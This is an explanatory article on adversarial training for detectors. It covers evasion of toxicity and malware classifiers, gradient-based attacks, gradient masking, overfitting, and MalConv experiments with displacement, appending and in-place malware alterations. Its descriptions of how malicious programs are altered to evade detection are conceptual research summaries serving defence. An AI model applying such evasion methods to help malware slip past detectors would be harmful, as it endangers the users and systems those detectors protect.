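# How the Choice and Quality of Adversarial Training Samples Affect Detector Robustness

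## Detectors, evasion and adversarial training

A detector is a classifier that identifies whether an input belongs to an unwanted class, such as malware, toxic comments, machine-written essays, or prompt injections (instructions hidden in text that an AI system will read). Developers usually build detectors with machine learning. They collect and label examples of wanted and unwanted inputs, then adjust a model until its outputs agree with the labels. Anyone who wants a malicious program or an abusive comment to get through can alter it until the detector classifies it as harmless. This is usually called evasion, and NIST, the US standards institute, counts it among the most widely studied attacks on machine learning.

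Adversarial training is the main countermeasure. Developers add altered inputs of this kind to the training data, with their correct labels, so that the detector learns to recognise them. How much this helps depends on which alterations the data include and whether the labels are right. If the data include only misspelled insults, the detector has no examples of reworded insults to learn from.

### From a score to a decision

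Most detectors output a score, often between 0 and 1, and the operator chooses a threshold. The detector flags inputs that score above the threshold and passes the rest.

Perspective, a service from Google's offshoot Jigsaw, gives comments, such as one calling another forum member an idiot, a toxicity score between 0 and 1. The service will close at the end of 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. A plugin from the forum software maker Discourse compares the score with thresholds that each site can set. The plugin flags a post that scores above one threshold, and uses another to decide when to ask writers if they are sure before they post. According to the plugin's documentation, the standard model at its default threshold flags a friendly post with a swear word in it, while a separate Perspective model for severe toxicity does not.

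A malware detector does the same with program files. MalConv, a neural network that many researchers use as a test case, reads up to 2 megabytes of a file's raw bytes and outputs a score for how malicious the file appears. Without being told which bytes matter, it learns whatever patterns separate malicious files from benign ones in its training data, and some of those patterns have little to do with what the program does when it runs.

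To evade either detector, the attacker has to lower the score while preserving the input's intended effect. This is fairly easy with the comment. The attacker can misspell the insult, swap it for a synonym or rephrase the sentence, and its target will still understand it. Programs are harder to alter safely, because a careless change to a single byte can stop the whole file from working. In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues studied three families of attacks that keep the program working. Appending attacks add bytes at the end of the file, where the computer never executes them. In-place attacks replace instructions with others that do the same thing. Displacement attacks move code to another part of the file and fill the gap with instructions that have no effect.

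The original comment or program is called the seed, and the altered version is called an attack sample, or adversarial example. An attack sample is valid only if it still belongs to the unwanted class, so the comment must still be insulting and the program must still cause damage.

*A Survey of Robust Adversarial Training in Pattern Recognition* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2022) classifies attackers by what they know. White-box attackers have the model's design and parameters, and perhaps its training data, while black-box attackers see only its outputs. Most real attackers are black-box, but researchers still test with white-box attacks because these show how a model performs in the worst case.

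### Counting hits, false alarms and evasions

Suppose developers test a malware detector on 10,000 benign files and 1,000 malicious ones. The detector flags any file that scores above a threshold, and the developers raise that threshold until it flags only 10 benign files. Its false positive rate, the share of benign files it flags, is then 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. It still flags 960 of the malicious files, so its true positive rate is 96% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Both rates are needed to judge a detector, because it could catch all malware by flagging every file or avoid false positives by flagging none.

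An attacker then alters 200 of the 960 files that the detector caught. Of these, 150 score below the threshold, but 50 of those 150 no longer run. Removing the 50 broken files from the 200 leaves 150 valid attack samples, and the detector passes 100 of them as benign. The attack success rate is 100 in 150, or about 67%. Counting the broken files would have given 150 in 200, or 75%.

The false positive rate has to be low because benign files vastly outnumber malicious ones in ordinary use. A scanner that checks a million clean files raises 10,000 false alarms at a 1% rate and 1,000 at 0.1%. Lucas and colleagues describe the true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate as a standard measure for malware detectors, and MalConv reaches 96.08% on it. Other work allows more false alarms, so the published figures are not directly comparable. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family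 and Type* (2026) reports 94.48% for the detector released with EMBER2024, a public dataset covering more than 3.2 million files, but at a 1% false positive rate. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, 2025) also presents a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that a group of antivirus products initially missed, and the same detector does substantially worse on these.

A good true positive rate on ordinary malware is weak evidence that a detector resists evasion. Lucas and colleagues attacked MalConv with altered versions of 100 malicious programs. MalConv had flagged all the originals with high confidence, so the misses must come from the alterations. Displacement attacks succeeded 90% of the time, appending attacks 84% and in-place attacks 26%. An attack counted as a success when the file's score fell below the 0.1% threshold. They set this threshold separately for each detector, so a different threshold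 can by itself change the reported success rate.

### The training objective

Before training against an attacker, developers have to state what the attacker may do. They usually write P(x) for the set of allowed alterations of an input x, all of which still belong to the same class as x. For an image, P(x) might contain every picture in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount ε. For a program, it contains versions that behave identically, and for an insult, versions that are still insulting. Only the image case has a simple formula. For programs and text, researchers instead use a list of transformations that they trust to leave the class unchanged.

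Ordinary training looks for the model parameters that make the total error on the training data as small as possible. Adversarial training adds a term for the worst alteration of each input:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)} \Big[ \lambda \max_{x' \in P(x)} L\big(f(x'),y\big) + (1-\lambda)\, L\big(f(x),y\big) \Big]$$

Here x is a training input and y its correct label. The detector f has adjustable parameters θ and gives x the score f(x). L is the loss, a number that is small when the score fits the label and large when it does not. "Max over x′ in P(x)" means taking the highest loss among all allowed alterations x′ of x. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much that worst case counts relative to the unaltered input. The sum runs over the training set, and "min over θ" means choosing the parameters that minimize it.

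The most common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the detector gives to the correct label. For example, a malicious file that scores 0.95 has a loss of 0.05. Suppose P(x) contains just two altered versions of that file, one scoring 0.60 (loss 0.51) and one scoring 0.10 (loss 2.30). The maximum loss is 2.30. With λ at 0.5, the file contributes about 1.18 to the sum, nearly all of it from the version that scores 0.10, so training concentrates on correcting the detector's error on that version.

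Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary training, and setting it to 1 discards the unaltered inputs. The common choice is 0.5, and Lucas and colleagues followed it by filling half of each eight-file batch with altered files. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used 0.5 as an initial guess, found that it worked well enough and did not explore other values.

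The label in the formula needs more scrutiny than the weight. x′ is given the label y of its seed, which Goodfellow and colleagues compare to a labeller that copies labels from nearby points. The copied label is correct only if everything in P(x) belongs to the same class as x. If an alteration turns an insult into a harmless remark but the label stays the same, training on it teaches the detector to flag harmless remarks.

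Trying every member of P(x) is out of the question, so the maximum is always an approximation. For images there is a quick one. When the input changes by a small amount δ, the loss becomes roughly L + δ·∇L, where the gradient ∇L records how the loss responds to each pixel. If no pixel may move by more than ε, this is largest at

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

so every pixel moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method. Putting δ back into the approximation gives the original loss plus ε times the summed absolute size of the gradient. Qian and colleagues use this to explain why adversarial training works: to a first approximation, it is ordinary training with a penalty on how sharply the loss reacts to small changes near each training example.

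*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps instead of one large one and returns to the allowed set whenever a step leaves it. Training then updates the parameters θ on the resulting x′ as if it were an ordinary example. Danskin's theorem implies that this update also lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for these networks, but the loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

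If the worst-case loss for an input x is close to zero, no alteration in P(x) can fool the detector on that input. This guarantee covers only alterations in P(x), and it fails if the search during training was too weak to find the ones that fool the detector. The search is also harder for text and programs, because they are discrete and can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. According to *SCAT* (2023), work on text usually keeps the min-max scheme and draws x′ from discrete alterations.

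### Three ways to use attack samples

The maximum in the formula depends on the detector's current parameters, which change with every training step, so following the formula exactly would require developers to keep generating new attack samples. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) use the term "adversarial training" only for this continuous version, in which the attack runs against the latest state of the model and the resulting samples are used in the next round of training. They estimate that it requires 8 to 10 times the computing resources of normal training.

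Adversarial retraining is much simpler. The developers run an attack over the training set once, add the altered inputs to the originals and train again on the enlarged set. This works for any kind of model, including those without gradients, and it suits attack samples written by people, who cannot supply a new batch every few seconds. The drawback is that the fixed samples were the worst cases for the old detector, and the retrained one may have different weaknesses that the samples do not cover.

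Adversarial fine-tuning trains the model in two stages, first for a number of passes on ordinary data only, then for some further passes on attack samples only. Only the second stage, which is short, takes more compute than normal training.

Real projects mix these approaches. Lucas and colleagues started from a fully trained MalConv model, as in fine-tuning, but kept unaltered files in every batch and made each attack sample against the newest parameters. In its original form, an in-place attack took an average of 4,424 seconds per file, so one pass through their data would have needed about 31 years of computing. They reduced a pass to between one and ten days by cutting the attacks short, speeding up the code and spreading the work over more than 140 parallel processes. Lucas, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*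 that heavy computing continues after training, because measuring the finished detector's robustness takes many more attack samples.

### Early history

Spammers were evading mail filters before adversarial training existed, and by 2004 they were padding their messages with innocent words to do it. The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who found that changes too small to notice could make an image classifier fail, and that the same altered image often fooled other networks too. They also mixed a continually refreshed pool of such images into the training data, aiming to improve accuracy on ordinary handwritten digits. Test error fell below 1.2%, against 1.6% for a network of the same size with a standard safeguard against overfitting. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues made the samples fast enough to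 generate for routine use and also measured resistance to attack. Error on attack samples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, whereas training on random noise left it at 86% or more. Mądry and colleagues then made robustness the goal, using the min-max form with λ set to 1. On handwritten digits their network kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it kept 45.8%, which they called "still far from satisfactory".

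Researchers soon extended adversarial training from images to the kinds of input that detectors handle. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016) applied it to text, computing a new worst-case change against the current model at each step. In *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018) adapted the min-max objective to malware features that are either present or absent, and generated only changes that preserve what the program does.

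## Why robustness depends on the attacks used in training

Developers cannot compute the maximum in the training objective exactly, so they run an attack and train on whatever it returns, a substitution that Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, write roughly as

$$\max_{x' \in P(x)} L\big(f(x'),y\big) \approx L\big(f(\mathrm{att}(x)),y\big)$$

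Here att(x) is the altered input that the attack finds. Since att(x) is one of the allowed alterations, its loss cannot exceed the true maximum over those alterations, but it can fall below it. A low training loss can therefore mean either that no allowed alteration fools the detector or that some do and the attack missed them.

An attack used in training may miss samples that evade the detector because it searches poorly or because it makes only one kind of change. For example, an attack that only swaps synonyms will never find a paraphrase that restructures the sentence, however long it runs.

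### A detector with two features

Suppose a detector computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and flags inputs that score 0.7 or more. A malicious input has both features at 1. Attack A lowers x₁ to 0.2, attack B lowers x₂ to 0.2, and the input stays malicious either way. With both weights at 0.5, the original input scores 1.0. Either attack lowers the score to 0.6, so the detector misses both attacked inputs.

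The developers now train on A alone. A doesn't change x₂, so training shifts weight from x₁ to x₂, and the weights end up at 0.1 and 0.9. Attack A now scores 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.92, so the detector catches it, and developers who tested only with A would consider the training a complete success. But attack B now scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, which is 0.42 below the threshold, compared with 0.1 below it before training.

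| Weights and threshold | Original | A | B | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5, flag at 0.7 | 1.0, flagged | 0.6, passes | 0.6, passes | 0.2, passes |
| 0.1 and 0.9, flag at 0.7 | 1.0, flagged | 0.92, flagged | 0.28, passes | 0.2, passes |
| 0.5 and 0.5, flag at 0.5 | 1.0, flagged | 0.6, flagged | 0.6, flagged | 0.2, passes |

Adding B to the training data doesn't fully solve the problem. If the weights sum to 1, A scores 1 − 0.8w₁ and B scores 1 − 0.8w₂, so the two scores always add up to 1.2. The detector can't catch both at a threshold of 0.7, because their scores would have to add up to at least 1.4. The developers can catch both attacks by going back to equal weights and lowering the threshold to 0.5, but the detector then also flags every benign input that scores between 0.5 and 0.7. An attacker who applies A and B together still evades the detector.

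Adding a third feature that neither attack can alter would help more than any choice of weights on the first two. If malicious inputs have x₃ at 1 and the weights are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, even the combined attack leaves a score of 0.84. This works only if such a feature exists and is rare in benign inputs.

### Training that weakens the attack

Researchers first encountered these problems at scale with image classifiers. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied adversarial training to ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. When they trained and tested with the fast gradient sign method, their network correctly classified 76.6% of unaltered test images but between 86.2% and 88.7% of attacked ones. The method computes its gradient from the true label, so the pattern of pixel changes carries information about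 that label, and the network had learned to use it. Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. They re-examined the digit classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues and found label leaking there too, on 79 of 10,000 test images, too few for anyone to have noticed.

The effect vanished with a one-step attack that doesn't need the true label and instead pushes an image towards the category the network rates least likely. Accuracy was then 77.3% on unaltered images and 72.0% to 73.4% on attacked ones. But when the same attack was run in many small steps, accuracy fell to 1.5% at the largest alteration size tested, compared with 0.7% for a network with no adversarial training. A network trained at one fixed alteration size also became robust only to that size, and the paper recommends drawing the size at random for each training example.

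Label leaking may not depend on the attack using the true label. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect with attacks that never use it. The paper attributes the effect to one-step training, after which a step along the gradient can lower the loss over a certain range of step sizes. If so, hiding the label from the attack removes only one cause of label leaking.

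Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) studied the same ImageNet network in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* and explained what had gone wrong. Training on a one-step attack can reach a low training loss in two ways. The network can become robust, so that no small alteration raises the loss by much. Or the loss can become so sharply curved around each image that the gradient there points in a useless direction, and the attack produces alterations that do little harm. The second outcome is a form of gradient masking.

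Several measurements pointed to masking. On an ordinary network, the one-step attack reached on average 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack could find. On the adversarially trained network it reached 7%. Images attacked through the trained network were also less effective against other, undefended networks, so the attack itself had become worse. The error rates are the clearest evidence:

| Attack on the adversarially trained network | Error rate |
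|---|---|
| None (unaltered images) | 22.0% |
| One step, computed on the network itself | 26.6% |
| One step, computed on another network and borrowed | up to 36.3% |
| Two steps, computed on the network itself | 58.3% |
| One small random step, then one gradient step | 64.8% |

An attack built with another network's gradients was more effective than one built with the attacked network's own, even though it was designed for a different target, because the other network's gradients were still informative. Starting with a random step also worked better than starting with a step along the attacked network's own gradient. This is a practical concern for detectors, since a black-box attacker can build samples on a substitute model and send them to the real one.

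Tramèr and colleagues responded with ensemble adversarial training, which also uses attack samples computed on other, fixed networks. The network being trained can't influence these samples, so it can't lower its loss by making them weaker. They then tested it with attacks from networks not used in training. The worst error rate fell from 40.8% to 34.0% with two outside source networks and 33.4% with three, while errors on unaltered images rose from 22.0% to 23.6% and 24.2%, respectively. Since the third source added so little, they concluded that most of the gain came from separating the attack from the network being trained, and only a small part from greater variety. Multi-step attacks computed on the trained network itself succeeded about as often as before.

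Gradient masking is still a problem. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) calls it one of the most common reasons why a defence appears to work and is later broken. The paper examines a then-new image defence by plotting the loss along two directions, one leading to a known attack sample and the other chosen at random at right angles to it. The surface was full of spikes, so an ordinary gradient attack had little chance of succeeding. Tramèr and colleagues had drawn a similar plot seven years earlier. According to the 2024 paper, two existing tests would have given strong evidence that the defence's original evaluation was untrustworthy.

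### Two kinds of overfitting

One-step training remained attractive because it takes little compute. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) showed that a small change made it effective: starting each attack from a random point within the allowed range before taking the gradient step. On CIFAR-10, models trained with the standard one-step method had 0% accuracy under a strong 50-step PGD attack. Adding the random start raised this to 44.0%, and a slightly longer step raised it to 46.1%. A fast version of full PGD training reached 50.7% but took 69 minutes, compared with 12 for one-step training.

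The 0% comes from a collapse that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. A reasonably robust network loses all its resistance to PGD within a couple of passes through the data, while its accuracy on the one-step training attack goes up. Wong and colleagues suspected that the training samples were too uniform. Without a random start, the one-step attack changes each pixel by exactly ε or leaves it alone, so the network never trains on changes between zero and ε. When they attacked the collapsed networks with PGD, the successful alterations did tend to fall in that range. Doubling the step size, which forces every alteration to the edge of the allowed range, brought the collapse back even with a random start.

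The collapse is easy to detect. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on a single batch of training data after each pass and stopped training when accuracy suddenly dropped. Stopping early left the standard version with 38.9% robust accuracy, but its accuracy on unaltered images was only 71.1%, compared with 85.2% for the collapsed network.

Later papers mostly agree on what happens but disagree about the cause. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) links the collapse to gradient masking, which would make it the same failure that Tramèr and colleagues found on ImageNet. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) defines it as overfitting to the weaker training attack rather than to the training data, and reproduces it with a different one-step attack. To prevent the collapse, researchers have since tried learned starting points, alterations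 carried over from earlier passes, and penalties that keep the gradients of altered and unaltered images similar. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) lists these fixes and says they don't adequately explain the mechanism. *SORA* (2026), which proposes another fast training method, still includes plain one-step training as a baseline for judging whether other methods avoid the collapse.

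Training with stronger attacks does not prevent every form of overfitting. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues with full PGD training and tracked the error on attacked test images. This error fell to 43.2% about halfway through training, shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, then climbed to 51.4% by the end. Error on the attacked training images kept falling throughout. On ImageNet, the test error rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting and distinguish it from catastrophic overfitting. In robust overfitting, the attack stays strong, but the network fits the particular training images too closely, so its resistance does not carry over to new ones.

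The remedy was to stop training early. None of the standard penalties or ways of enlarging the data that were tested did better on its own, with the partial exception of adding unlabelled images. TRADES, which many considered a substantial advance over PGD training, had a reported error of 43.4%. Plain PGD training matches this, with an error of 43.2%, if it is stopped at the right moment. That figure is the lowest test error at any point in training, so developers who choose the stopping point on separate validation data may do slightly worse. They also need attacked examples in that validation data.

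### Training against several attacks at once

The two-feature detector couldn't catch both attacks at its original threshold. Tramèr and Boneh asked whether something similar holds more generally, and studied two ways of limiting how much an attacker can alter a sample. An ℓ∞ limit caps the change to each feature, so the attacker can change everything a little. An ℓ1 limit caps the total change, so the attacker can change a few features a lot.

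The theoretical example has two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. One feature, x₀, equals y most of the time. The other d features are noisy, each with an average of yη, where η is small and shrinks as d grows. A classifier that uses only x₀ resists small changes to every feature, but one large change to x₀ defeats it. Adding up the d noisy features instead protects the classifier from that large change but leaves it vulnerable to a small shift of 2η in each of them.

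Tramèr and Boneh prove that every classifier has an error rate of at least 1/2 when averaged over the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer. Suppose the ℓ1 attacker reverses x₀ in an input from class +1, and the ℓ∞ attacker raises every noisy feature by 2η in an input from class −1. The altered inputs then follow the same distribution, with x₀ pointing to −1 and the noisy features pointing to +1, so whatever answer the classifier gives is wrong for one of them. Tramèr and Boneh prove a nearly identical result for ℓ∞ changes combined with small rotations and shifts of an image.

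They say themselves that such distributions are much simpler than real data. The argument also depends on there being no other features to fall back on, like the third feature in the earlier example. So they measured the trade-off on real images, using two ways to train on several attacks. The "max" strategy runs every attack on each input and trains on whichever sample has the highest loss. The "avg" strategy trains on all of the samples and averages their losses. In the test on CIFAR-10, the attacker could pick the better of the two alteration types for each image:

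| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy under the worse of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks |
|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 only | 53.1% |
| Both, "avg" | 59.4% |
| Both, "max" | 61.1% |

Networks trained separately on each attack kept 71.0% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks and 66.2% against ℓ1 attacks. A single network with no trade-off could therefore have reached 66.2% in the combined test, and the "max" network fell about 5 points short. In most experiments, the trade-off lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points. Leaving an attack out of training can lower accuracy far more, depending on the attack. Training on ℓ1 alone gave substantial protection against ℓ∞ attacks, but training on ℓ∞ alone gave very little against ℓ1 attacks. When rotations replaced ℓ1 attacks, training on ℓ∞ alone left 8.7% accuracy, compared with 65.7% for training on both ℓ∞ attacks and rotations.

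The result was worse on handwritten digits, where a network trained on three types of alteration kept only about 52% accuracy. The network had learned to ignore faint pixels, which defends well against small changes across the whole image. But this also flattened the gradients that the other two training attacks relied on, so those attacks rarely succeeded and training appeared to work. Attacks that don't use gradients then exposed the weakness. Researchers had generally assumed that training on strong multi-step attacks avoided this problem, known as gradient masking.

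Tramèr and Boneh also tested an attacker who mixes two alteration types within one budget, say 40% of one and 60% of the other. This attacker is weaker than the one in the two-feature example, who used both A and B in full. They prove that mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes gives no advantage against a linear detector. In the two-feature example, half of A plus half of B moves the input to (0.6, 0.6), which scores 0.6 under equal weights, the same as either attack alone. Mixing small pixel changes with rotations did help the attacker, lowering the accuracy of the "max" networks from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on digits. Training on each family separately therefore doesn't guarantee protection against combinations.

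The computation required by both strategies grows in proportion to the number of attacks. *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020) describes a later method, MSD, which instead builds a single alteration by comparing all the alteration types at every step and choosing the one that raises the loss most.

### Choosing alterations and seeds

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, argue that an attack can be too strong to train on, which qualifies the earlier advice to use the strongest one available. A ten-step attack may fool the network at step five, then keep altering the image until it lies deep among the images of another class. The network then has to separate two classes whose examples overlap, and its accuracy on ordinary images falls.

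"Friendly" adversarial training stops the attack soon after it succeeds. Formally, instead of maximizing the loss, it minimizes the loss over the alterations that the network gets wrong by at least a small margin ρ. In practice, a setting τ fixes how many more steps the attack takes after its first success. Suppose successive steps lower a malicious file's score from 0.95 to 0.70, 0.45, 0.20 and 0.05, and the threshold is 0.5. Ordinary PGD training uses the version at 0.05, with a loss of 3.00. Friendly training uses the version at 0.45, with a loss of 0.80, if τ = 0, and the version at 0.20 if τ = 1. If the attack never succeeds, friendly training uses the strongest version the attack found, as PGD training does.

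In friendly training, the attack automatically gets harder over time because a more robust network takes more steps to fool. Zhang and colleagues report better accuracy on unaltered images with competitive robustness, and less computing because many attacks end early. The method may suit text and programs, where each additional change risks spoiling the sample and making its label wrong. But it still relies on the attack to find the right kind of alteration, so it doesn't help against kinds that the attack leaves out.

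Developers can also choose which seeds to attack. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, scored every training image by its learning stability:

$$s(x) = \frac{\text{number of passes in which the network classifies the attacked } x \text{ correctly}}{\text{total number of passes}}$$

An image scores 0.75 if the network classifies it correctly under attack in 150 of 200 passes. The ranking of images stayed similar across networks and training methods, which suggests that it reflects the images themselves. The lowest-scoring images looked ambiguous, and a small alteration made them hard even for people to identify. Dong and colleagues inspected these images and concluded that wrong labels were not the main reason for the low scores.

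They then removed images from the bottom of the ranking and trained again from scratch. With PGD training, they could discard up to 40% of CIFAR-10 and lose less than one percentage point of robustness. The same held for up to 60% of CIFAR-100 and 50% of Tiny-ImageNet, which have more categories. Removing the same number of images at random reduced robustness quickly. Removing only the lowest-ranked images slightly improved robustness on CIFAR-10. Robust overfitting also disappeared from PGD training on CIFAR-10 once about 30% of the images were gone. This is strong evidence that hard seeds contribute to overfitting, because a smaller training set would normally make it worse. The gap between accuracy under PGD and accuracy under AutoAttack, a more reliable test, shrank as well, so low-quality seeds had been making networks look more robust than they were.

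Other researchers have kept all the seeds but weighted them differently, with differing results. Dong and colleagues cite one study that found misclassified examples matter most for robustness, and another that found emphasising examples that already resist attack improves robustness against certain attacks. They present removing seeds as a way to study the problem and don't claim that it competes with the best training methods.

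Developers would have reason to hesitate before deleting hard seeds from a detector's training set. In ordinary training, the least stable half of CIFAR-10 gave higher accuracy than the most stable half. A malware detector's least stable seeds could well be the malicious programs that most resemble legitimate software, which the detector particularly needs to learn.

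## How strong and how varied the training attacks are

Researchers can set the strength of an attack on images with one number, ε. For attacks on programs they need at least two, which limit how long the attack searches for changes that fool the detector and how much of the file it may change. Lucas and colleagues varied both when they trained MalConv against displacement, appending and in-place attacks. They also compared training on one of these attack families with training on all three.

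Their data consisted of 278,316 Windows programs that first appeared in 2020, about half of them malicious. A file counted as malicious if at least 40 antivirus engines flagged it and as benign if none did. This rule keeps labelling errors rare, but it leaves out the ambiguous files that a detector meets in practice. The attacks work only on files that a standard tool can break down into instructions, and 126,009 files qualified, compared with 200 in earlier work on the same attacks. Starting from many programs matters because a detector trained on many versions of a few programs could learn to recognise them by memorising the bytes that the attacks never change.

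Lucas and colleagues tested each trained detector the same way they had tested the original MalConv. They used the same 100 malicious files, none of which were in the training data, and reset the threshold to give a 0.1% false positive rate. Each attack could search for up to 200 steps, and they ran it five times because the outcome varies by chance. Displacement and appending attacks could enlarge a file by up to 1%, 3% or 5%, and the success rates below are averages over these three limits unless stated otherwise.

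### Random and optimised alterations

Developers can apply harmless-looking changes to a program at random, much as they might rotate or crop photographs to enlarge an image dataset. An optimised attack makes the same kinds of change but uses the detector's gradient to select those that push the score towards the wrong answer. Lucas and colleagues trained on both versions and tested with the optimised one:

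| Attack used in training and testing | No adversarial training | Trained on random changes | Trained on optimised changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 90% | 78% | 13% |
| Appending | 84% | 79% | 30% |

Training on random in-place changes did not protect the detector against the in-place attack, which succeeded 26% of the time both before and after. This training run was less than half as long as the others, but that doesn't explain the failure, because an even shorter run with optimised in-place samples reduced the success rate to 15%.

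Random changes didn't save enough time to be worth considering. For displacement and appending attacks, optimised samples took only 12% to 20% longer to make than random ones. For in-place attacks, optimised samples were faster, at 132 seconds per file compared with 478.

The difference probably arises because random bytes seldom match the patterns the detector is most sensitive to. They barely raise the loss, so they are a poor substitute for the loss-maximizing attack in the training objective. Goodfellow and colleagues had seen much the same with random noise on images.

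### How long to search

An optimised attack improves its sample step by step, and every step takes computing time. For displacement attacks, most of the benefit came from the first step:

| Search steps per training sample | Average time per sample | Displacement success after training |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | – | 90% |
| 1 | 28 seconds | 30% |
| 3 | 45 seconds | 16% |
| 5 | 63 seconds | 13% |
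| 10 | 101 seconds | 9% |

The first step lowered the success rate by 60 percentage points. Going from five steps to ten lowered it by only 4 percentage points and added 38 seconds per sample. The true positive rate stayed between 94.6% and 95.0% throughout, so the longer searches did not noticeably harm ordinary detection.

These detectors trained on attacks of ten steps or fewer and withstood test attacks of up to 200. The ImageNet network of Kurakin and colleagues learned to resist a one-step attack but failed against a multi-step one. These results conflict less than they appear to, because a step against a program does more than a step against an image. An image attack moves once along the gradient in each step, while a program attack passes through all of the program's functions and tries to change each one. Even one pass was a strong attack, since most displacement attacks on the original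 MalConv succeeded within the first.

In-place attacks needed more passes. Training on one-pass attacks reduced their success from 26% to 18%, and training on ten-pass attacks reduced it to 7%. In-place attacks use four kinds of replacement, and Lucas and colleagues point out that several passes can combine these in ways a single pass cannot.

Longer searches also made displacement training more useful against the other attack families. When the search went from one step to ten, the in-place attack's success rate fell from 19% to 13% and the appending attack's fell from 79% to 55%. Lucas and colleagues attribute the large drop for appending attacks to the filler in displacement samples, which becomes more evasive as the search goes on. Appended bytes are also a solid block chosen to mislead the detector, so training on well-optimised filler exposes the detector to similar content.

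The number of training samples affects both robustness and the detection of ordinary malware. After 10,000 batches, less than a fifth of the full run, displacement training had already reduced the success rate of displacement attacks from 90% to 21%, averaged over the four search lengths. The remaining 45,000 batches reduced it only to 14%, but over the same period the true positive rate recovered from 89.8% to 94.8%. Developers who stopped as soon as robustness levelled off would have a detector that missed about twice as much ordinary malware as the fully trained one.

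Nobody knows how much a full 200-step search during training would add, because such a run would take too long to be practical.

### When the alterations are too large

For displacement attacks, the size limit used in training hardly mattered. A detector trained only on files enlarged by up to 1% resisted the 3% and 5% attacks about as well as one trained on all three sizes, and its true positive rate was slightly higher (95.5% vs. 95.0%).

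For appending attacks, however, training on 1% samples alone reduced attack success to 30% and the true positive rate to 90.1%. When Lucas and colleagues added the 3% and 5% samples, the true positive rate fell from the original 96% to 17%. All three attack families then succeeded 94% of the time, so the detector did worse against the appending attack than it had with no adversarial training.

Training on stronger attacks can make attacks easier because it can raise the detection threshold. The test set holds 13,926 benign files, so a 0.1% false positive rate allows about 14 false alarms, and the threshold must be just above the score of the next-highest-scoring benign file. Suppose that score is 0.60 before training and 0.98 afterwards. A malicious file scoring 0.97 would have been clearly detected under the old threshold but now passes unaltered, and one scoring 0.99 needs only a slight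 change to get through.

The 94% attack success rate counts every altered file that scores below the threshold, including files the detector would have missed unaltered. Because the detector catches only 17% of malware, it probably missed most of the test files before the attack began. The detector is still useless, but the 94% is a poor measure of how well it resists alteration.

### Training on several families

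The next table compares detectors after a full training run on one family or on all three. The displacement and in-place rows are averages over the four search lengths.

| Training samples | Displacement success | In-place success | Appending success | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 26% | 84% | 96.1% |
| Displacement | 14% | 15% | 65% | 94.8% |
| In-place | 81% | 10% | 83% | 95.4% |
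| Appending (1% only) | 66% | 16% | 30% | 90.1% |
| All three | 14% | 13% | 21% | 91.2% |

Training on any of the three attack types helped against in-place attacks, which were the weakest to begin with. In-place training did almost nothing against displacement or appending attacks. Training on either of those two helped against the other, but the detector still missed about two thirds of the other's attacks.

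Mixed training came close to the best result in every column and defended against appending attacks better than training on appending samples alone. It used the same number of batches as the single-family runs, so each attack family supplied only about a third of the samples. Lucas and colleagues give two reasons why appending attacks still succeeded less often: detectors learn to resist them from relatively few samples, and training on displacement samples also helps.

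They also describe the mixed detector as notably weaker against displacement and in-place attacks than detectors trained on those families alone, which let through 9% and 7% respectively. However, those specialists were trained on ten-step samples, and the mixed detector on five-step ones. When trained on five-step samples, the displacement specialist let through 13%, one point less than the mixed detector. Much of the mixed detector's apparent weakness may come from the shorter search.

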